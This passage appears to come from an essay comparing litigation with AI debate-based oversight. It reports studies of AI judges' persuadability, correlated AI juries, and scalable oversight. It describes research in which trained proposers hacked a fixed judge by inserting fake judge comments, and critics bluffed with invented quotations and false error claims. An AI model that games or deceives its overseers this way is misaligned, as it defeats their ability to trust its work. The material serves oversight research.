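In his *Afterword* (1975), Galanter compared these ideas with court records. In Baltimore, Cleveland and Milwaukee, businesses and government bodies won outright in 65 percent of their suits against individuals, while individuals won outright in only 20 percent of their suits against organisations. Part of the gap could come from the kinds of cases each side brings, since an unpaid bill is easier to prove than a faulty oven. Organisations also did better within almost every common type of case, but Galanter conceded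 he had no direct evidence that their strategic advantages were the reason. Later research has found much the same ranking. According to *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, governments have generally done better than businesses, and businesses better than individuals.

### When chance picks the lawyer

Comparing people who have good lawyers with people who don't is misleading, because lawyers and clients choose each other. Philadelphia came close to solving this problem by accident. Since April 1993, a court clerk has assigned every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer to the city's public defenders. The other four get private lawyers appointed by a judge. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, followed 3,157 of these defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

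Some defendants changed lawyers after the assignment, often because the public defenders had a conflict of interest. By the formal arraignment, 59 percent of defendants assigned to the public defenders were represented by one, compared with 16 percent of the others. The assignment therefore changed the kind of lawyer for about 44 in every 100 defendants. Of those assigned to the public defenders, 19.5 percent received life sentences, compared with 26.2 percent of the rest. Dividing the 6.7-point gap by 0.44 gives a reduction of about 15 points in the chance of a life sentence for the defendants whose kind of lawyer depended on the assignment.

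After adjusting for defendants' records and charges, Anderson and Heaton estimate that having a public defender rather than an appointed lawyer cut the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points, or 62 percent. Expected time in prison fell by 24 percent, or about two and a half years. The murder conviction rate fell by 19 percent, but that result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. About four in five defendants were convicted of something, whichever kind of lawyer they had. In 89 cases where one defendant had a public defender and the other had an appointed lawyer, 25 of the public defenders' clients were acquitted on every charge, compared with 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients.

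The appointed lawyers had fewer resources and less financial incentive to prepare. They received a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, regardless of the hours they worked. A full day in court paid $400, so five days of trial paid as much as all the preparation. They also needed a judge's approval to hire an expert. The public defenders were salaried and worked in teams of two, with investigators and a small fund for experts. Their clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and Anderson and Heaton suggest that many of them avoided a murder conviction by admitting to a less serious crime. Nobody knows which sentences were right, but the two groups of defendants were alike on average, so differences in what they had done can't explain the difference in their sentences.

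Lawyers made a large difference in New York's housing court too. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment that gave lawyers to randomly chosen low-income tenants. Courts entered final judgments against 22 percent of the tenants with lawyers and 51 percent of those without. The city later extended free representation to poorer tenants one area at a time. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* found that tenants who gained lawyers through this expansion owed less money and faced fewer eviction warrants.

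*Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) found no clear benefit from an offer of legal help. The study followed 207 people in Massachusetts with disputes over unemployment benefits, who were randomly assigned to get or not get an offer of help from Harvard law students. About 76 percent of those with an offer won, compared with 72 percent of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The offer also slowed the cases down.

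The result differed partly because roughly half of the people who were not offered a representative found one elsewhere, so the experiment compared more help with less help rather than help with none. Unlike in a normal trial, the judges also questioned witnesses themselves and were used to people without lawyers, so they did part of the work that a lawyer does in housing court. The parties' resources probably matter less when the judge investigates.

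### What happens when both sides can spend more

In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula for contests in which spending more improves a side's chance of winning. In a version for lawsuits, if the owner spends *x*, the manufacturer spends *y*, and the owner's case is *a* times as strong as the manufacturer's, she wins with probability *ax*/(*ax* + *y*). The naive jury in Froeb and Kobayashi's model divided the money by the same rule, using the numbers of heads and tails instead of the dollars spent.

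If the owner's case is twice as strong and both sides spend the same amount, her chance of winning is 2/(2 + 1), or two in three. If the manufacturer spends four times as much as she does, her chance is 2/(2 + 4), or one in three.

The formula also explains why both sides overspend. With $90,000 at stake, each side does best by spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens at $20,000. Together they spend $40,000, yet the owner's chance is still two in three, the same as if each had spent $2,000. But either side would lose by cutting back alone. If only the owner drops to $2,000, her chance falls to one in six, so she saves $18,000 but loses $45,000 in expected winnings. Half of the $40,000 also pays for arguing the weaker case, and Tullock preferred inquisitorial courts partly because he thought adversarial ones wasted so much effort on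 misleading the judge.

Now suppose the manufacturer is a repeat player, and a loss would cost it $360,000, counting later claims. The owner still spends $20,000, but the manufacturer's best choice rises to $80,000. The ratio is again four to one, so the owner now loses two times in three despite having the better case. Together they spend $100,000, which is more than the amount in dispute. This can happen even if the manufacturer is no richer than the owner, because it has more at stake.

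The effect of spending depends on the judge. If quadrupling the spending only doubles its effect, for example, the outspent owner's chance of winning rises from one in three to one in two. If the judge finds all the evidence, spending has no effect and the owner's chance returns to two in three. The Massachusetts hearings were probably closer to this second case than the New York housing court was.

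### AI judges and better advocates

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much an advocate's quality sways an AI judge. They used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, because the disagreement showed that competent lawyers could come down on either side.

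Four models, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted as advocates. Each wrote ten arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case, for a total of 1,200. For half of them, the advocate saw only the facts and the legal question. For the other half, it also read a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. Suttle and Lillis then repeatedly drew a case at random, along with one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and asked 20 judges to decide it. Some of the judges were the same model allowed different amounts of reasoning. The judges gave about 24,000 verdicts in all.

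Every advocate argued both sides equally often on average, so an advocate whose arguments made no difference would win half the time. The stronger advocate won more often before every judge. Suttle and Lillis put its average win rate at 58 to 71 percent, depending on the judge, although the highest figure in their table works out to 70. The strongest advocate beat the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, between 63 percent and just over 90 percent of the time. In Tullock's model, an advocate would win an even case 90 percent of the time by outspending the other nine to one.

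The large closed models were among the judges least affected by differences in the advocates' strength. The stronger advocate won about 60 to 63 percent of the time on average when Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 was the judge, and 66 to 79 percent in the most lopsided pairing. The 90 percent figure came from a DeepSeek chat model.

Suttle and Lillis warn against simply picking the judge with the lowest score, because a judge that can't tell a good argument from a bad one will also split its verdicts evenly between strong and weak advocates. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest score when it did almost no reasoning. But it changed its verdict 58 percent of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two arguments, and 82 percent of the time when they gave it a single argument against its first opinion. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger reasoning budget, the figures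 were only 11 and 7 percent. Gemini's verdicts seem to have reflected a stable assessment of the case, while GPT-5-nano seems to have been close to guessing.

An advocate can win by making a better point or by presenting the same point more attractively, but only a better point gives the judge new information. To separate the two effects, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o argue against itself and gave only one copy the real lawyers' arguments. That copy won 56 to 68 percent of the time, depending on which of four judges decided. GPT-5.1 gained less from the same help, winning 51 to 59 percent of the time, perhaps because it had already thought of most of the points. Better points therefore help somewhat, but giving all the advocates the real arguments narrowed the gap between them only slightly, and the change was small enough to be due to chance with every judge.

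Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on just 100. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o the least convincing, but neither graduate ranked it last, so the AI judges were probably responding to something the graduates didn't value.

In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle concludes that the more persuadable a judge in a real court is, the more it helps to be able to pay for the best advocate. The experiment can't show that better advocates made the verdicts worse, because the cases had no agreed right answer. It also had no human judges for comparison, so they may be just as easy to sway. Most AI oversight concerns questions that do have right answers, which give a competent judge more to base a decision on. But the judge in such a contest is usually weaker than the advocates,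 and Suttle and Lillis found that the large closed models were the most likely to form their own view.

### When the overseer falls behind

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens as the gap in ability grows. It treats oversight as a game in which a more capable model tries to get something past an overseer, and it rates both sides with Elo scores, which are used in chess. The Elo formula for a player's chance of winning is Tullock's formula in another form. Every 400 points multiply a player's strength by ten, so a player 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11, or about 9 percent.

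A model with much higher general ability isn't necessarily much better at a particular game. Engels and colleagues therefore estimated how quickly skill at each of four games rises with general ability, which they took from public chatbot rankings. They then projected how often the overseer would succeed against a model 400 points ahead of it in general ability, allowing for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next stronger one.

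| Game | Projected success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden killers | 13.5% |
| Finding back doors hidden in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

All four figures fall further as the gap widens. Debate scored far higher than the other games, which suggests that a more capable model gains less from its ability in debate. Still, a judge who chose between two sides at random would be right 50 percent of the time.

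### What self-play makes equal

The simplest way to close the gap is self-play, in which one model learns to argue both sides. The opponents then have the same skill and general knowledge. Both are what Galanter calls repeat players, since each side has learned from all of the model's thousands of debates. A proposer that trains against a critic that never changes is more like the oven manufacturer, which faces a new one-shotter every time.

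Self-play also makes it easy to stop the two sides from trying to outspend each other. The developer pays for both and can give each the same number of words and the same amount of hidden reasoning. Because the debaters don't pay for these resources, they will probably use all they are given, but they can't exceed the limit.

Even so, evenly matched opponents don't guarantee the right result. With equal spending, the side with twice the merits still loses one time in three. "Merits" in the formula also includes how easy a case is to argue before a particular judge, which may have little to do with whether it is true. A false answer that sounds familiar can be easier to defend than a true one that takes ten steps to explain. If the false answer is twice as easy to defend and budgets are equal, the side defending the true answer wins only one time in three. In Irving and colleagues' digit game,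 the liar won some of the time even though the players were evenly matched. The honest side may also need far more computing to make its case.

A critic that is a copy of the proposer doesn't know everything the proposer knew when it did the work. For example, a proposer that has written 500 lines of code may have noted in its hidden reasoning that it never tested one of them, but the critic sees only the code.

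People who challenge AI systems in court have a similar problem. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) found that the company usually controls the model, its data and its logs, and often has most of the experts and computing power as well. In 21 of the 24 proceedings the paper examined in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, courts refused to order its release. In one exception, in New Jersey, the defence could point to an audit of a similar program. That audit had found an undocumented design choice that made defendants look guiltier.

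Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. Someone who can't see inside a system may learn almost as much by running it many times. The same should hold for a critic, which could test the 500 lines of code on thousands of inputs without reading the proposer's reasoning. That takes computing power, and a developer may give the critic less of it than it gives the proposer. Kenton and colleagues' critic, for example, wrote only short critiques of full solutions, although the same model played both roles.

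### Paying for the weaker side

Governments try to correct unequal resources by paying for public defenders and legal aid. An AI developer can do this more precisely because it sets both sides' budgets. Suppose finding a flaw is twice as hard as hiding it. Under Tullock's formula, a critic with the same budget as the proposer wins one time in three, and a critic with twice the budget wins half the time. To win nine times in ten, the critic would need 18 times the proposer's budget. Extra resources work well against a small handicap, but overcoming a large one takes far more of them. They also don't help a critic that is no better than the judge at recognising errors.

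How an advocate is paid matters as well as how much. Philadelphia, for example, paid its appointed lawyers a flat fee, which gave them no financial reason to prepare. Similarly, an AI critic with ample resources has no incentive to look hard for flaws if its reward doesn't depend on the verdict. The developer therefore has to reward it for results, which risks encouraging false accusations.

Legal aid can also raise costs for people outside the courtroom. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) found that New York's free lawyers for tenants raised advertised rents by $22 to $38 a month within two years, so tenants who never went to court paid for part of the programme. A developer who gives AI critics extra computing time may check fewer answers to save money.

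New York can use income to decide who gets a free lawyer, but a developer can't give extra resources to the honest debater, because if it knew which one was honest it wouldn't need the debate. When two models defend rival answers, equal budgets are the only neutral choice. With a proposer and a critic, the developer can instead give the critic a larger budget if it thinks that checking is harder than writing, or that a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. Whether this works is still unclear, since the closest thing to a test, Arcadia Alignment's experiment with stronger critiques, was inconclusive.

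AI judges favour the stronger advocate, much as courts do. In court, differences in skill and spending help repeat players, but a developer can use self-play and fixed budgets to remove these differences between AI advocates. The advantage then goes to whichever side has the easier case to argue or knows something about the work that its opponent can't see.

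## Can advocates win by exploiting the judge?

Suppose the bakery owner's lawyer has photographs of a child burned in another fire, which involved a different oven from the same manufacturer. The photographs have some relevance because they show that the company's ovens can be dangerous. But they would also make the jurors angry, and the jurors may then not care much whether this oven was faulty. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets the judge exclude the photographs if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs their value as evidence. The same test applies to evidence that would confuse or mislead the jury, waste time, or repeat what the jury has already heard.

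American courts normally admit any evidence that makes a disputed fact even slightly more or less likely, but the exceptions take up most of evidence law. Many of them guard against mistakes that jurors predictably make. For example, a prosecutor generally can't use a defendant's old burglary to argue that he tends to commit burglaries, because jurors would probably give it too much weight.

Professional judges make predictable mistakes too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) cites research in which trained judges relied too heavily on the first figure they heard and misread statistics. They also overestimated how foreseeable an event had been once they knew it had happened.

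### Picking the court and studying the judge

Lawyers also look for the leanings of particular courts. In 2015, patent owners filed roughly four in ten new US patent lawsuits in a single federal district in eastern Texas, which had a reputation for favouring them. The Supreme Court restricted this practice two years later, in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods*. Litigants who can't choose the court can still study the judge, using statistics that companies sell on how often a given judge grants a given kind of request. In 2019, France made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict their rulings. In jury trials, lawyers question potential jurors and reject some of them.

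AI debaters can't pick their judge, because the developer does that. They can learn its habits, though, and evidence rules are one possible defence.

Some writers on AI safety have proposed borrowing those rules for debate. A developer could train debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or have a separate model remove those arguments before the judge reads the exchange. The second method would work better than its equivalent in court, because a judge who decides a case without a jury sees the photographs before excluding them.

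One objection is that courts didn't choose their rules purely for accuracy. If the manufacturer redesigned its thermostat after the fire, the owner generally can't use the redesign to prove that the old one was faulty, even though it seems relevant. The rule exists partly so that companies won't delay safety repairs for fear of lawsuits. A client's conversations with a lawyer also stay secret, whatever they would reveal, to protect the relationship. Supporters of the proposal reply that such rules are a minority, and that courts interpret the secrecy rules narrowly because they make the truth harder to find.

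The people who wrote the rules may also have been wrong about what misleads a jury. Some philosophers of law think jurors should see almost all relevant evidence, while others cite psychological research showing that people consistently overrate certain kinds. Courts can't easily settle this, but an AI developer can run the same thousand debates with and without a rule and count the correct verdicts, so the legal rules are most useful to developers as a list of things to test.

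### A judge that never learns

Training a model against a fixed judge is an extreme form of studying a judge's habits. A lawyer may appear before the same judge a few dozen times, whereas the judge evaluates a model constantly during training, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

Winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues note that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the problem. The model doesn't have to notice a weakness in the judge or plan to use it. If confident wrong solutions win slightly more often than hesitant ones, they become more common during training. A human judge might eventually see through the trick, but a judge whose settings never change will remain just as easy to fool.

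The trained model was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. On its own, the judge could solve about 67 percent of them. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

Kenton and colleagues compared several ways of rewarding the model. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution before ruling. In debate, it also read a critique, and in a longer version of debate it read the proposer's reply as well. Another run had no judge and rewarded the model whenever its final answer matched the answer key, which gave a rough estimate of how much the model could learn from perfect verdicts. In all the other runs, the researchers used the key only for measurement.

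They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge whose verdicts are always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth. It exposes judges that approve too much. In an invented example, 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its coefficient is

(70 × 15 − 10 × 5) / √(80 × 75 × 25 × 20) ≈ 0.58.

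Now suppose the proposer becomes more persuasive, so that the judge approves 74 of the correct solutions and 20 of the wrong ones. Approvals rise from 80 to 94, which looks like progress to anyone who doesn't know which solutions are correct, but the coefficient falls to 0.34.

The baseline run followed this pattern, while the share of correct answers peaked and then declined. The proposer learned to declare problems flawed, write authoritatively and insert fake comments from the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments, and by the 60 percent mark nearly all of them did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge never changed, so the solutions must have caused this.

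### What the critic added

With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the impersonation did not take hold. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent in the baseline and 77.3 percent with the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 2.1 points, or 45 percent, of the 4.7-point gap. Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.9 percent probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's.

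Two points is a small gain, and debate took longer to reach its peak. Only half of each training batch went towards writing solutions, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. It is more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak, because on tasks without an answer key, a developer can't tell when a model has stopped improving and started hacking the judge, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

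For debate to help, the critic had to learn along with the proposer. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than the baseline, and sometimes did worse. Letting the judge declare a draw didn't help either. Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side without a critic, and the proposer hacked the judge even faster than in the baseline.

A rebuttal made no difference with the ordinary judge. To test whether it would help a weaker one, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge did worst with no critic, better with a critic, and best when the proposer could also reply. With the reply, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and a single critique. An extra turn of argument can apparently make up for part of a judge's weakness.

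### When the critic hacks the judge

The good results depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic's replies grew much longer, and it soon won almost every exchange because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to how far it went over. These limits kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic started using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated again.

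A word limit curbs repetition, as Rule 403 allows a judge to do, but it also restricts good arguments. A critic who has found a subtle error in a long proof may need more than 150 words to explain it. The limit in training was the same for every problem, whereas a judge in court can allow more time for an important witness.

Word limits weren't enough to keep the critic from exploiting the weakened judge. When there was no rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and put its claims in capital letters. The judge could have checked the quotations against the problem and solution it was given, but it was easily swayed. The software that Michael and colleagues used to mark genuine quotations would have stopped the fake ones from working. When the proposer was allowed to reply, it also used capitals and accusations, but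 the judge went back to looking at the mathematics and its verdicts improved.

Rewards affected the models' behaviour more than instructions did, but they overrode a bad instruction only where the judge could catch the bad behaviour. In one test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it followed the instruction, and sometimes mentioned it in its solution. By the end of training it ignored the instruction and solved problems about as well as the ordinary version. But when the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it reported arithmetic errors that did not exist, and training did not correct this because the judge kept accepting them.

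It is also hard to train a critic to persuade with the truth. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it became accurate. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its rulings too inconsistent. A critic can therefore recognize a wrong solution and still lack a quick way to convince the judge, which makes bluffing relatively attractive.

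Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the developer restricts the players. A developer can notice a critic that wins nearly every exchange without having an answer key, but it is harder to spot a critic that wins half its exchanges with bluffs, or a word limit that blocks good arguments along with bad ones. The researchers could check their limits against known answers, but that check isn't available in areas such as open-ended research, where they think debate would be most useful.

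### Can rhetoric sway human judges?

Liu and colleagues tested whether human judges have similar weaknesses. They had AI models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most often blamed. Each side made three speeches and could use only facts from the story.

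The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four ways. They rearranged facts so that early information would colour what followed, added fallacies such as false dilemmas, added technical or legal jargon, or made the speeches longer. They rewrote the truthful side's speeches in half of these debates and the other side's in the rest. With the four original debates, this produced 68 versions. Each of 369 participants read one version and chose which suspect was guilty, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer.

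The rewriting shifted choices towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to turn an even split among readers into about 59 percent for that side. Estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but chance could explain any one of them alone. The study therefore gives decent evidence that this kind of rhetoric works, but almost none about which technique works best. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not come from length alone.

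Liu and colleagues tried each debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. They rewrote the debates that failed until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on at least one AI judge, not manipulative rhetoric in general. Developers should probably still worry about this figure, because training also keeps whatever has worked on the judge, and repeats the selection far more often.

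The experiment was also unfavourable to debate because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the false dilemma. Irving and colleagues hope that opponents in a debate will do this. A live opponent might have reduced the effect, but the study can't show by how much.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. However, the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also have arisen because the first two stories were easier. A developer can easily address order effects by running every debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did.

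The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others, so recognising a trick may protect people from it. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and participants may have been quicker to call a side biased because they had already rejected its case.

Participants who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. Some legal scholars have recommended checklists that make judges consider each relevant factor before they decide, and Liu and colleagues suggest adapting them for debate. For instance, a judge could have to check what evidence supports each claim and whether the other side answered it. Nobody has yet shown that this would help, and people who look for physical evidence may be more careful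 readers anyway.

### Would a jury be harder to exploit?

Several judges with different exploitable habits should be harder to fool than one. Suppose each judge is right 70 percent of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. A majority of three is right 78 percent of the time, and a majority of nine 90 percent. A trick that works on one judge would then usually fail on the rest.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent AI judges really are. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. If *k* judges have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, they are worth about

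*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. In the main test, *φ* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error rates, but whose errors were independent, would have reached 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9 percent of the time.

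Using models from different companies didn't prevent correlated errors. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with only the best model from each developer was worth even fewer independent votes than the full panel of nine. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Giving the more accurate judges extra weight barely helped.

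Kohli estimates that human panels were about twice as independent. That comparison probably overstates their independence, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their reading was scored as correct.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, found much the same with small models that checked answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55 percent of the time. The best possible jury of three from the top five judges reached 89.61 percent. The gain was small because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. When the judges discussed a case and revised their verdicts, they did worse than the strongest of them alone.

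The judges in that study could see a reference answer, which a judge overseeing a stronger model wouldn't have. Without one, judges might disagree more often, but they might also rely on the same habits, such as trusting long or confident answers.

Laddha and colleagues also gave the judges different instructions, such as to be strict or lenient. Without reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, one of the larger models, varied by only 0.08 points across six such instructions. The accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell by more than 10 points when it was told to be lenient. Replacing an easily influenced judge with a steadier one would probably help more than adding two judges with the same weaknesses.

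A single corrupted judge can also distort a standard panel's score without limit, as Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL*. They propose a more robust way to combine the scores. Comparing a mean with a median shows the general idea. If two judges score an answer 6 and 7 and a proposer tricks the third into giving it 100, the mean is about 38 but the median is still 7. A median doesn't help when the same trick works on two of the three judges, and Kohli's results suggest that this will happen often.

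Courts commonly assign judges at random to stop litigants from choosing one. A developer could likewise randomly assign a different judge to each debate. Debaters would then gain little from exploiting one judge's peculiarities, but training would still reward any trick that works on most judges.

### Why a rare mistake can be enough

An occasional error does little damage if it comes up by chance, but in a debate the dishonest side may be able to steer the argument towards it. Partly for this reason, the UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate. The institute describes a debate as a tree of smaller and smaller questions, with human judgments at the ends of the branches.

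Irving and colleagues' prime-counting game shows how the steering could work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 32 primes from 1 to 128, when there are 31. The judge classifies every number in the range correctly except 91 (7 × 13), which he believes is prime. Each time Bob asks Alice to split her count, she puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Bob finds the lie every time and challenges that half. After seven splits, the only question left is whether 91 is prime, and the judge rules for Alice.

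This judge is right about 127 of the 128 numbers, or more than 99 percent, but Alice can win every time with the same lie. Bob could point out that 7 × 13 is 91, but that helps only if the judge accepts the correction. A jury helps only if most of its members know that 91 isn't prime, so a panel of copies of the same model would all make the same mistake.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make the theoretical argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. As Carro and colleagues describe it, systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury may reduce the danger. If the jurors share a bias, a majority vote will not correct it, however large the jury. Voudouris and colleagues therefore argue that a jury's average accuracy matters less than how it handles the worst claims a debater can lead it to.

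No experiment has yet given juries a fair test, which would train debaters against the jury itself and then check whether its verdicts stayed accurate. Panels of people were more accurate after debate in Carro and colleagues' study, and discussion helped mixed panels of AI models, but the debaters had to defend assigned statements and couldn't look for the jurors' blind spots.

The same failure occurs in oversight by AI models. Kenton and colleagues found that both proposers and critics learned to win by exploiting the judge's mistakes. They only partly prevented this by training an opponent alongside the proposer and strictly limiting what the opponent could write.

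## Can one side bury its opponent or the judge in material?

A side can win without misleading anyone if it produces more material than its opponent or the judge can examine. In court, this happens mostly during discovery, when the two sides exchange documents. Document dumping means handing over so much that the other side will probably never find the important part.

### How a document dump works

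The bakery owner's lawyer doesn't know what is in the oven manufacturer's files, so he asks for every document about the oven's safety. The manufacturer's lawyers would need time to pick out the relevant ones, while copying whole folders costs almost nothing. So the manufacturer sends 200,000 pages of emails, invoices and test data in no particular order, including a one-page memo in which an engineer warns that the thermostat sticks.

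In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, so the owner has to pay someone to review the documents she receives. At one minute a page and $50 an hour, reviewing 200,000 pages would take about 3,300 hours and cost about $167,000, but her claim is worth only $90,000. She could pay someone to read a tenth of the pages, which would give her a one in ten chance of finding the memo. She could instead search the files for "fire", but that would miss the memo because the engineer wrote "thermal event".

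The manufacturer may not have planned any of this, since a broad request tends to bring in a lot of documents. Dumping works even when it is unintentional, because sending a document takes far less work than finding it among the others.

Two of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure are meant to prevent this. Rule 26 limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case. The court considers, among other things, how much money is at stake, what resources each side has, and whether the burden of a request outweighs its likely benefit. A judge could therefore narrow the owner's request to documents about the thermostat. To prevent disorder, Rule 34 requires the sender either to produce documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business or to label them to match the request. Unless the request specifies a form, the sender must produce electronic files as it ordinarily keeps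 them or in another reasonably usable form.

A company can also use proportionality to justify handing over too little. In copyright lawsuits against Meta and OpenAI, Cen and colleagues found disputes over whether the requested access was too costly or technically difficult to provide.

In *Venture Corporation Ltd. v. James P. Barrett* (2014), two related companies sued Barrett over the ownership of three patents for air-monitoring equipment, and he countersued. He wanted their documents sorted by request. The companies ignored Rule 34 and sent him about 41,000 pages on a flash drive and by email, in folders with no index and nothing to show whose files they were. At one minute a page, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 17 weeks to read them.

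Paul Grewal, the federal magistrate judge, called document dumps inefficient at best and at worst "a tactic to work over the requesting party". He gave the companies 21 days to label the documents or explain where each had come from, and to supply searchable text. But he refused to make them pay Barrett's legal costs, partly because Barrett had wrongly insisted that labelling was always compulsory and had been slow to complain. The companies only had to do what they should have already done, and a party that expects no worse penalty has little reason to avoid dumping documents.

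### Several hundred million pages

Criminal cases can involve far larger files. In 2006, a jury convicted Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, of conspiracy, securities fraud and other crimes. Prosecutors had given his lawyers access to an open file of several hundred million pages. At one minute a page, one person would need about 2,500 working years to read 300 million pages. Skilling argued before the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the file's size effectively hid evidence in his favour, which prosecutors have a duty to disclose (*United States v. Skilling*, 2009).

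The court rejected the argument because the prosecutors had made the file easier to use. It was electronic and searchable, and they had also supplied indexes, a set of documents they considered important, and access to databases from other Enron lawsuits. Nothing suggested that they had found evidence favourable to Skilling and hidden it in the file, and they were in no better position than he was to find any. However, the court warned that prosecutors might violate their duty if they padded a file with pointless material or hid favourable evidence they knew about in it.

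### Is this a common problem?

Most civil cases look nothing like Skilling's. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed lawyers about specific civil cases that had closed in late 2008. *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009) reported median total costs of $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. Discovery made up about 20 percent of plaintiffs' costs and 27 percent of defendants'. Median discovery spending was 1.6 percent of the amount at stake for plaintiffs and 3.3 percent for defendants. More than 60 percent of the lawyers thought discovery had produced the right amount of information. The lawyers surveyed also thought discovery should make up a larger share of costs in a typical case, 33 percent according to plaintiffs' lawyers and 40 percent according to defendants'.

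The largest cases, where dumping is most likely, have little effect on these medians. At the 95th percentile, total costs were $280,000 for plaintiffs and $300,000 for defendants. Someone requested electronic documents in 30 to 40 percent of the cases that had any discovery, and about a quarter of those requests led to problems, most commonly a dispute over the burden of producing the documents. Problems with electronic documents therefore arose in roughly one in ten cases with discovery, and only some of those problems would have involved dumping.

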